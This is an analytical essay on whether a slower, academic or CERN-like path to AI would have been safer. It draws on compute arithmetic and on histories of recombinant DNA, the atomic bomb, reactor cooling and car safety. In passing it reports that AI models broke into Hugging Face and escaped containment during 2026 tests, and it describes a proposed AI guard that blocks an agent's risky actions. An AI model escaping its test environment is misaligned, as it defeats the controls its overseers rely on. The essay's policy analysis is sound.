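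In this facility the best researchers would have criticised one another's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. AGI might have come ten years later. New medicines would have come sooner than that, because researchers would have used parts of the work to build specialised systems along the way. Hassabis said in another 2026 interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, that the delay might even be two decades. He wanted this care mainly for the later stages. A listener's notes on an earlier interview, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, record that he thought a "CERN for AI" best for the last few years before AGI.

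Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that people who believe the fate of humanity depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would win a navigation contest. He considers such harms avoidable side effects of pursuing superintelligence, but he does not ask for a different kind of institution. He thinks progress could continue without the race, because many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that play games or study proteins, have little to do with large language models.

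A third group objects to the size of the models. Karen Hao's examples of a better path include Mozilla's speech recogniser. Sarah Myers West helps run the AI Now Institute, which criticises the large technology companies. She says there are "many different ways of building AI", some of which need much less power. She doesn't think it's a coincidence that the industry settled on very large models while companies that rent out computing dominated its labs.

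Hassabis and Newport disagree about what went wrong. Hassabis thinks products started the race, because chatbots turned AI into something companies could improve with engineering and money. Newport thinks the labs would behave better if they cared more about useful products. To limit the risks, supporters of a smaller or slower path variously rely on scarce compute, later release, checks by other scientists, ethics boards, freedom from investors, and narrower aims.

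### How universities lost the frontier

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured the shift to industry in the journal *Science* in 2023, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives their main figures. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* bring the story closer to the present. (HAI is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.)

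| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went to industry | 21% in 2004 | Nearly 70% in 2020 |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| Benchmarks on which industry had the best model, alone or with a university | 26% in 2013 | 90% in 2022 |
| Notable models from universities and from industry | 15 and 51 in 2023 | 1 and 87 in 2025 |

The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand and keeps revising its list, so the last row is approximate. The difference in resources is just as large. In 2021, US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Meta announced it would buy 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in the same week that Princeton announced it would buy 300.

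But universities began to lose the field before it became expensive. Google spent less than $1,000 on building its first transformer in 2017, which any computer science department could have afforded. Google got there first because it had already hired many of the people who might have done it elsewhere. By 2023 the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost almost $200 million, and universities could no longer compete. Keeping frontier AI in universities would have required keeping the researchers there in the early 2010s, when few governments saw any reason to pay them more.

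### Whether scarce compute would have set a limit

A lab with little compute can still improve its algorithms, and better algorithms get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose a university has a thousandth of a frontier lab's compute. It can match today's frontier models once algorithms are 1,000 times more efficient. If that takes *t* years, then 6ᵗ = 1,000, and

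*t* = ln 1,000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 years.

At this rate, scarcity delays a dangerous ability by about four years but does not prevent it. If a frontier lab's model can help someone make a biological weapon today, a university's model will be able to do the same in about four years, though the frontier labs will have more capable models by then.

How long the delay lasts depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, cites an older estimate of threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for models that catch up with earlier ones.

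| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to make up a thousandfold gap in compute |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 years |
| 3 times | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years |

The highest figures are doubtful. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post objected that they depend on a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor algorithms. Comparing other models with these inefficient ones can exaggerate gains in efficiency.

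A more serious problem is that all these rates come from a world with frontier labs in it. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research (Kaplan, 2026). If every lab had been as poor as a university, algorithms would have improved more slowly for everyone.

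A formula used by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives an idea of how much more slowly. It makes the speed of progress in software proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the same researchers and a thousandth of the compute, progress would be about 22 times slower, because 1,000^0.45 ≈ 22. The 3.9 years would become 86.

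That is probably far too long. Economists fit formulas like this to much smaller changes, and this one doesn't match the past. Algorithms improved quickly from 2012 to 2023, the years the threefold estimate covers, although for most of that time even the largest language models used less than a thousandth of the compute that frontier models use now. But the easiest ideas may have come first. Hassabis's guess of ten years corresponds to efficiency that doubles every year, which seems believable for a field of small labs.

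Some ideas would have been hard to discover without large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little, or even harm, in a small training run and help much more in a large one. In his invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. A university that tested it in a small run might reasonably drop it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the most important innovations from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that did impressive work with limited compute, also work best at scale.

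This means that scarce compute slows progress more effectively, but also that ending the scarcity is more dangerous. Chips would have kept improving for games and film studios. If universities had refined their algorithms for ten years and a company had then tried them with 1,000 times the compute, it would have gained several years of progress at once. It would also have discovered what the neglected ideas could do at full scale, and nobody would have been prepared for the result.

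BLOOM, another of Hao's examples, shows that researchers can build a large language model with public compute. Its makers trained it on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022, about two years after OpenAI released GPT-3. They took care over its data, but they made it almost exactly the same size as GPT-3.

Universities may be closer to the frontier today than chip counts suggest. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Klyman and colleagues report that Switzerland's national supercomputing centre has the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s for academics. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. The centre could not give one project the whole machine for that long, and its users don't know Anthropic's methods.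 But the main obstacles are now those methods and the compute needed to find them, rather than the final training run.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) found Kaplan's figure alarming because many plans for controlling AI assume that governments can watch every computer large enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models and may leave out the strongest. Even so, a policy that relies on scarce compute has to become stricter as algorithms improve.

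### What a laboratory like CERN would have changed

CERN is large, and its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, fills a tunnel 27 kilometres long. A CERN for AI could therefore have had as much compute as a frontier lab, so its advantage would have had to come from how its staff worked.

At CERN, different teams check each other's results. Two groups, ATLAS and CMS, searched for the Higgs boson with separately designed detectors, and both had found it by the time they announced the discovery in 2012. An AI laboratory could ask a second team to repeat every important safety test with its own methods. Frontier labs rarely do this for one another, since it would mean handing a rival their best model.

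Before CERN switched on the collider, some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 a group of physicists reported that cosmic rays had been causing similar and more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Most of the group worked at CERN, so even this laboratory largely assessed its own safety, though anyone could check the argument. AI researchers have no such evidence, because superhuman AI has never occurred in nature.

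Peer review would have helped less than people might expect. Reviewers judge whether a paper's claims are sound, usually months after the work is finished. They don't decide whether anyone should have done it, and they rarely get to test the model.

Academic publishing also works against the delay from scarce compute. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, and universities reward researchers for publishing theirs. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) argues that this openness built modern AI, because each group could improve on what others had shared. The companies have since become secretive. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the year's 95 notable models. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026), Hassabis told Albergotti that commercial pressure had reduced open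 publishing, and Albergotti suggests that this secrecy may be slowing AI down. If so, an academic AI field would have had less compute but wasted less of it repeating other people's work.

Openness helps outsiders find faults, and it is probably worth having for ordinary faults, such as bias against some job applicants. But publishing a method that makes a model much better at designing viruses would give everyone the method at once, and nobody could take it back.

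#### Later release

Hassabis himself acknowledges a drawback to keeping AI in the laboratory. He told interviewer Cleo Abram that no developer fully understands a system until millions of people have used it, and that gradual release gives society time to adjust.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. Staff who hold 10,000 test conversations have a 1% chance of seeing it. If a million people each have one conversation, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see it. Releasing a model widely is therefore a good way to find faults that do little harm each time, but a terrible way to find out whether it can help someone start an epidemic.

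The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, which also shows that a model can do damage without being released. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests and added monitoring afterwards. A public laboratory would have needed equally strong barriers. Universities would have had to learn to build them, because their networks exist largely to help people share things.

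Newport would answer that a calmer laboratory would never have run those tests so carelessly. He blames the carelessness on OpenAI's determination to do well on a hacking test it saw as a milestone. One of his readers objected that somebody has to test agents that work for long periods without supervision, since criminals and other states will use them anyway. The reader added that models from other companies had escaped too. The need for testing is a good reason to run the tests, but not to run them with poor barriers. Newport is right about the barriers whether or not he is right that superintelligence is far away.

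#### Ethics boards

University ethics boards mostly exist to protect the people researchers study. A board may have nothing to review when a team trains a model on public text, even if the model could later harm millions of people.

Two cases show what can go wrong in computing research. Around 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota secretly submitted flawed code to Linux, the software that runs most of the internet's servers, to see whether its maintainers would notice. The university's ethics board concluded that this was not research on people. When the maintainers found out, they barred the whole university from contributing. A few years later, a team from the University of Zurich had AI programs post more than 1,000 comments on a Reddit forum to test how persuasive the comments were. Some of the programs posed as trauma counsellors or victims of rape. An ethics committee had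 advised the team to inform people as far as possible and obey the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.

Google's executives ended up reviewing DeepMind's work themselves, so a university committee would at least have been more independent. But it would have needed a wider remit and the power to say no, which most such committees have never had for this kind of work.

#### Freedom from investors

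Without investors, nobody at a lab would stand to gain billions of dollars from an early release. That is a real advantage, because money can strongly affect judgement. But scientists also race for discoveries, grants and prizes.

In 2011 two university laboratories, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers had public money and no product to sell. They wanted to know which mutations would warn of a pandemic, much as AI labs say they must build dangerous models to study them. A US advisory board first asked them to leave out important details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Critics thought the knowledge was not worth the risk of an accident or of someone copying the work.

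A CERN for AI would also have depended on governments, which have their own reasons to hurry. Hassabis describes two races today, one between companies and one between the United States and China. A public laboratory could have ended the race between companies without ending the one between countries. CERN's convention bars it from military work, but its members agreed to that for physics with no obvious military use, and they might not have accepted it for AI.

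### The safety record of academic laboratories

Universities have a mixed record with other dangerous research. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after the disease had disappeared in nature. Scientists were growing the virus on the floor below her. The World Health Organization had refused to make the laboratory an official smallpox centre, partly over safety concerns, but it had no power to stop the work.

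More ordinary accidents have also exposed weak supervision. Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, died in January 2009 after a chemical that ignites in air set fire to her clothes. She was not wearing a protective coat. In 2011 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, said it had details of 120 explosions, fires and chemical releases at university laboratories since 2001. The following year the chemical company Dow began teaching several universities its safety methods.

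The record gives no reason to assume that a laboratory is careful because it belongs to a university. Professors have wide freedom, and students do much of the practical work and then leave, so safe habits are hard to maintain. A chemical company can dismiss a manager who ignores the rules more easily than a university can dismiss a famous professor. Universities don't report accidents consistently enough for anyone to compare their accident rate with that of companies. Academic biologists have, however, shown restraint that few companies can match, as when they agreed on limits to genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

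Most of these accidents hurt a few people in one building. Academic scientists took risks with smallpox and bird flu, which are closer comparisons for AI because they can spread.

### Narrow aims

AlphaFold is the best evidence for a different path. It predicts protein structures and can't be used for unrelated tasks such as hacking a bank. DeepMind used it to predict about 200 million structures and released them for free, and Hassabis says three million researchers in 190 countries have used them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 150,000 structures that scientists had determined over 50 years. By its account, the training took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips a few weeks, which a good university could have afforded.

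Small general models have improved too. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but does about as well on several tests, mainly because its makers chose their data more carefully. This supports West's claim that developers can build useful AI with much less power, but it weakens the hope that small models will be safe because they are weak. Both models came out in 2025, so a smaller organisation needed only months to match some of a frontier model's abilities.

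A narrow purpose limits what a system does by itself more than what people do with it. In 2021 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, slightly changed a program they used to design medicines so that it favoured poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX.

Many of the injustices that worry critics such as Timnit Gebru also come from small systems built for one purpose. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial programs for analysing faces, which were tiny compared with today's chatbots, were biased by sex and race. Keeping AI small would have reduced its energy and water use, and probably the danger of losing control of it, but it would have done little to stop police from relying on a faulty program.

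So narrow aims are the most convincing of the proposed safeguards against a system that pursues its own goals, but a weaker safeguard against misuse. Companies would also have been tempted to abandon them. People like to ask one program about everything from cookery to tax, so a company that sold 50 narrow systems would probably have lost customers to a rival with a single general one.

### Whether companies would have scaled anyway

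Hassabis's plan was unrealistic because nobody could have ordered companies to stay out of AI. Google and OpenAI would have overtaken a slow-moving public laboratory unless governments had also restricted what the two companies could do.

An agreement may once have been easier. Hassabis told Albergotti that only a few dozen people once worked seriously on AI, and that most were good friends. But when he described his plans for AGI to investors in 2010, they were confused, and he raised only a couple of million dollars. Few governments would have founded a new CERN for something that investors could not take seriously. By the time governments believed in AGI, the companies had customers and little reason to join.

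Hassabis had some choice about where to work. He has said that he would have pursued AI in a university or anywhere else if DeepMind had not worked out, but he started a company and then sold it to Google. If he had spent more time in a university, he would have had less compute and might have watched other people build AGI. Builders usually make this argument, and his case shows how hard it is for one person to act on a wish that can only be fulfilled if everyone shares it.

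Builders can also object that safety researchers in a world of small models would have had nothing to study, because some faults appear only in capable ones. That is true, but nobody would have been exposed to those faults either. The objection becomes serious if somebody eventually builds a large model, because safety researchers would then face its worst faults with little practice. A slow public laboratory could have reduced this problem by making its models larger in small steps and studying each one before building the next, though ordinary universities with fixed budgets could not have done this.

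The delay would still have been valuable. Ten more years would have given researchers time to work out how to look inside small models, and legislators time to write laws. They might not have used that time, since people seldom prepare for a technology they have not seen. ChatGPT got more politicians to think about AI in a few months than researchers had in the previous ten years.

### Attempts at a middle way

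Nobody can now put frontier AI back into universities, but several projects try to give researchers outside the companies more resources. Their aims differ, and some would speed up the AI race.

Public compute is the most common approach. A US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource to give academics access to computing and data, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. That is about 2% of what OpenAI raised in March 2026. Klyman and colleagues call the pilot version an excellent start that needs much more money. The resource could let university researchers test safety methods on mid-sized models, though they would still need a company's permission to study its best model.

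European leaders have used Hassabis's phrase for a different purpose. In February 2025 the European Commission announced 20 billion euros for huge computing centres where European scientists and companies could train very large models, and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. The plan shares costs as CERN does, but it does not call for the patience that Hassabis admired.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants a research commons where leading scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing and publish their findings. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge mistakes, and that good intentions "are not a governance system". He accepts that a commons could not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will push its researchers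 towards ideas the labs have overlooked.

Konwinski's proposal addresses the complaint that a few companies decide who may study frontier AI, but it would do less to slow anyone down. A well-funded commons that published its methods would help every lab, including the reckless ones. The commons would be safer if its members agreed beforehand which results to hold back, but his main concern is that too much of the field is already closed.

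Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero comes closest to combining independence with a narrow aim. He launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and report when those estimates were uncertain. The system would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world.

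A company could use such a system to guard an agent. The system would estimate the chance that each action would cause serious harm before the agent took it, and block the action if the chance was above a set limit. The limit would have to be very strict. If it were one in 10,000, and an agent took 10,000 actions a day that each fell just below it, the company could still expect about one serious harm a day. But a stricter limit would block more harmless actions, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to relax it.

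LawZero has no shareholders, so its staff can spend years on a design that may never sell. But Bengio has said that an AI guard must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors. LawZero's $30 million is about a quarter of what Anthropic raised in its first round in 2021. That is enough to test its ideas on smaller models, but it will need support from a government, a very large donor or a frontier lab to build a guard for the strongest ones.

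## Who made earlier technologies safe

Even if LawZero builds a reliable guard for AI agents, companies will have to choose to use it. Car makers once faced a similar choice. Weingroff (2021) recounts in *A Moment in Time* that Ford marketed a car with many new safety features in 1956, but it sold badly and the industry then dropped safety from its advertising. Knowing how to make something safer is often not enough, so it helps to ask of any earlier technology who saw the danger first, who knew how to fix it, who forced the fix, and what happened to the risk.

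### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the new DNA as it multiplies. But strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease.

Scientists working on recombinant DNA were the first to worry about its risks. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, put off a plan to insert DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli* after other biologists objected. Three years later he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join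 DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile research.

The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

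The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers and others, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the risk increased. The riskier experiments required specially equipped laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and scientists were not to attempt the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned these precautions into rules, and a scientist who broke them could lose a grant.

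Most of the people at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments, and the organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes. They also did not consult the people who lived near the laboratories. In 1976 Harvard planned a new laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. The city council then asked for a halt to the riskier work while a board of residents studied the question. The board included a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil company, but nobody who worked on recombinant DNA.

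After hearing evidence for months, the residents advised the city to let the research go ahead under the federal rules, with a few extra precautions. The council made their recommendations law in February 1977. The scientists got most of what they wanted, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. This is some evidence against the fear that the public would ban whatever it does not understand.

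The danger turned out to be smaller than Berg had feared. In the late 1970s government scientists fed and injected mice with *E. coli* that carried DNA from a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules in 1978. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the experiments in the letter. The precautions may have prevented one, but most of these experiments probably posed little risk.

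The scientists could not have known that in 1974, and a seven-month delay was worth accepting to find out more. It also helped that nobody had a product to sell. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) records that the techniques had "as yet" no practical application. Boyer co-founded Genentech the following year, and he might have found the letter harder to sign if he had done so in 1973.

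### Nuclear weapons

Time's *Doomsday* found only one precedent for the biologists' appeal. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, and a few other physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research in case Germany used it. A French team published its results anyway. That summer Szilard helped persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the warning led to the American bomb project.

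Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having built an atomic bomb. Szilard was then working at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, which had largely finished its part of the work. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that having less left to do gave the Chicago scientists more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues elsewhere.

Seven of them, including Szilard and the committee's chairman, the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent the government a secret report in June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics, or by buying up all the uranium. It warned that bombing Japan without warning would start an arms race and lose the United States the trust it needed for an agreement to prevent one. The report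 proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. After that, international inspectors could ration uranium ore or keep account of every pound mined.

They also thought that if no agreement was possible, the country should delay even a demonstration. They expected other countries to join the race "only reluctantly" as long as those countries had to guess whether a bomb would work.

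The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, predicted that other nations would take three or four years to overcome the American head start. The forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The report also urged a demonstration of the bomb before its use on Japan. But a panel of four leading scientists from the project, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

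Szilard then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which 69 colleagues in Chicago signed. It asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. According to an article from Indiana University, Szilard already knew that nobody could dissuade the government, but wanted scientists to "go on record" on moral grounds. President Truman almost certainly never saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

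Officials later drew up two lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were meant for retaliation. They suggest that someone was keeping track of the signers, but they don't show what happened to each one.

The scientists knew what the bomb could do, but controlling it required an agreement between governments, which they had no power to make. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. By the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads. International inspectors now track uranium much as Franck's committee suggested. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and treaties, fear of retaliation and luck have probably all contributed to that. Vaynman (2005),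 then at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that the questions the scientists had raised about controlling the bomb "linger unresolved".

The atomic bomb is the most uncomfortable case for builders who say "better us than them". The scientists built it mainly because they feared a German bomb, and most of them carried on after that threat had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left in late 1944 on learning that Germany had given up its bomb project, was a rare exception. By the time the others organised their objections, the Army controlled the bomb.

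### Nuclear reactors

A reactor splits uranium inside thousands of thin fuel rods, and water carries away the heat. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive waste in the rods still produces enough heat to melt them. An emergency system must flood the core with new water within about a minute.

In late 1970, engineers at a government site in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor. Escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too crude to show that a real system would fail, but the result contradicted the predictions of the computer programs companies used in designing real systems.

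The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to respond, but its two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, conflicted. In June 1971 it issued interim safety rules that every reactor then running or awaiting a licence could meet. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written soon after the dispute, describes experiments at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory in which fuel rods swelled and burst hundreds of degrees below the temperature the rules allowed. The AEC stopped funding those experiments the same month it issued the rules.

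Government engineers and advisers therefore saw the danger first. An AEC advisory committee had been asking for more safety research since 1966. But the public learned of the problem from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, and Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, led its work on this issue. Kendall later admitted that he was unsure of basic differences between the two main types of reactor when they published their first report.

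Kendall learned quickly. In November 1971 he and Ford visited Oak Ridge and were surprised to find that its scientists mostly shared their doubts. One of the laboratory's directors reported to the AEC that Kendall had been using its data correctly. Kendall had gained enough of what the sociologists Collins and Evans call interactional expertise to follow the engineers' arguments, and the engineers supplied the expertise he lacked.

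National hearings opened in January 1972. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), the hearing board consisted of AEC employees, and the Union of Concerned Scientists was technical adviser to sixty citizens' groups. The AEC would not let the groups summon witnesses or documents, but it released many internal memos after they threatened to sue. In one memo, two of the AEC's own specialists had warned that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors.

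The groups' lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked whether any of the AEC officials who had written the rules disagreed with them. One, Norman Lauben, reluctantly raised his hand. He said that if one number in the calculations were 20% lower, which was within the error of measurement, systems that met the rules might fail to prevent a meltdown. Stephen Hanauer, who chaired the group of officials, disagreed. Cherry then asked him which of the two men understood that subject better, and Hanauer answered that Lauben did.

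An Oak Ridge scientist later read out the names of 28 colleagues who had similar concerns. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy." Some who had disagreed lost their positions. Kendall told the board that the Oak Ridge experts knew more than he did, but that outsiders could "speak relatively freely".

The immediate results disappointed Kendall. In autumn 1972, with the hearings unfinished, the AEC told its local boards to go ahead with licensing 17 new plants. Its final rules, in December 1973, were only slightly stricter, and he had called the changes largely "cosmetic" when AEC staff proposed them. The institutional results were larger. In May 1973 the AEC took reactor safety research away from the official who had cut and censored it. The next year Congress abolished the AEC and gave reactor regulation to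 a separate agency.

Later and larger tests showed that emergency cooling worked better than the rules assumed, and in 1988 the regulator allowed companies to use less pessimistic calculations. Kendall and Ford had been right that nobody knew whether the systems would work, but the manufacturers' guess was closer to the truth. The hearings had mostly been about large broken pipes, but the first serious accident at a large American power reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened after a valve stuck open and operators who misread their instruments turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

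### Cars

In 1959 Volvo introduced a seat belt with one strap across the chest and another across the hips. Its inventor, Nils Bohlin, had designed ejection seats for aircraft. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* records that Volvo let every other car maker use the design for free.

American manufacturers were slower to act. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a future senator, and Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, each published an article in April 1959 arguing that the industry already knew how to build safer cars. In November 1965 Nader expanded his case into a book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He argued that cars should protect people when drivers made mistakes, because drivers would always make some, even if they were taught to drive better, as the usual advice recommended.

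The book sold steadily until General Motors made it famous by hiring private detectives to look into Nader's politics, friends and sex life. Weingroff reports that when two men followed Nader into a Senate building, a committee lawyer told his chairman that a strong car safety bill was now sure to pass. The head of General Motors apologised at a televised hearing. The Senate passed the bill by 76 votes to none, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966. The law let the federal government set safety standards for new cars.

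In 1972, government tests found that the Chevrolet Corvair, Nader's best-known target, handled no worse than comparable cars. But his broader point, that manufacturers could make crashes much less deadly, has held up well.

American roads did become far safer. The Nation's *On 50th Anniversary of Ralph Nader's Unsafe at Any Speed* gives a death rate of 5.50 for every 100 million miles driven in 1966. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts it at 1.10 in 2025, a fall of 80%. (NHTSA is the federal road safety agency that grew out of the 1966 laws.)

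That doesn't prove that Nader or Congress caused the fall. The rate had already dropped from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, while the federal government hardly regulated cars. It fell by about 4% a year then, compared with less than 3% a year after 1966. But early improvements may have been easier, since many roads were terrible and many drivers were new, and the rate had started to rise in the early 1960s.

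Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, tried to separate the causes. Deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% per mile between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles, including greater use of seat belts, cut the risk by 56%. Everything else, such as better roads, faster ambulances and changes in who was driving, cut it by 57%. These figures multiply instead of adding up:

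0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19

So 19% of the original risk remained, and vehicles and everything else contributed about equally.

Dividing the credit among inventions is harder. Kahane imagines 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Steering columns that absorb energy would save 12.1% of them, seat belts 42% of the rest, and air bags 25.3% of those still left. That makes 121, 369 and 129 lives, or 619 altogether. If the same percentages applied in the opposite order, the total would still be 619, but air bags would get credit for 253 lives, belts for 314 and steering columns for only 52. An air bag company and a steering column company could each choose the order that gave its product more credit, and both would have correct figures.

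Kahane also counts the lives saved by a safety feature whether the law required it or a manufacturer had already installed it, so the study cannot show how many lives the law saved. NHTSA, which published the study, writes the safety standards and so has an interest in the result, but it included the methods and computer programs so that others could check them.

Making a technology safe can take many people, as it did with seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern belt, and federal rules put belts into new American cars from 1968, but many people didn't wear them. States then began to pass laws requiring their use. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988, mostly because people started using belts that had been in their cars for years.

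### How far the four cases agree

| Technology | Who saw the danger first | Who knew how to fix it | Who forced the fix | What happened to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists doing the work | The same scientists | The scientists, then their government funder and a city council | Mostly smaller than feared |
| Nuclear weapons | Scientists who built the bomb | Nobody completely, since governments had to agree | Nobody in time | An arms race, but no use in war since 1945 |
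| Nuclear reactors | Government engineers and advisers | Government laboratories and manufacturers | Outside scientists, citizens' groups and Congress | Emergency cooling worked better than feared, but a core melted for other reasons |
| Cars | Engineers, doctors and officials | Mostly manufacturers | Nader, Congress and the states | Deaths per mile fell by about 80%, for many reasons |

People close to the technology saw the danger early in all four cases, which supports the builders' claim to know more. But they could seldom get their own organisations to act. With reactors and cars, the pressure to act came from people who knew less and had less to lose. Recombinant DNA is the exception, in a field where the builders were few, the delay was short and nobody had customers waiting.

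These are famous, well-documented American disputes, and such a sample makes critics look better than they were overall. Historians write more often about engineers whom managers ignored than about those whom managers thanked. Elisha Otis invented a brake that stopped a lift from falling if its cable broke, and no campaigner had to force him. He sold the idea in 1854 by having someone cut the cable while he stood on the platform. Critics who raised false alarms are missing from the table, unless Berg counts as one. The sample also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because no historians would be left to record it. Four cases can show that a route to safety is possible, but not how often it works.

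### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), explains why people so often act at the wrong time. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, people have built factories, jobs and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

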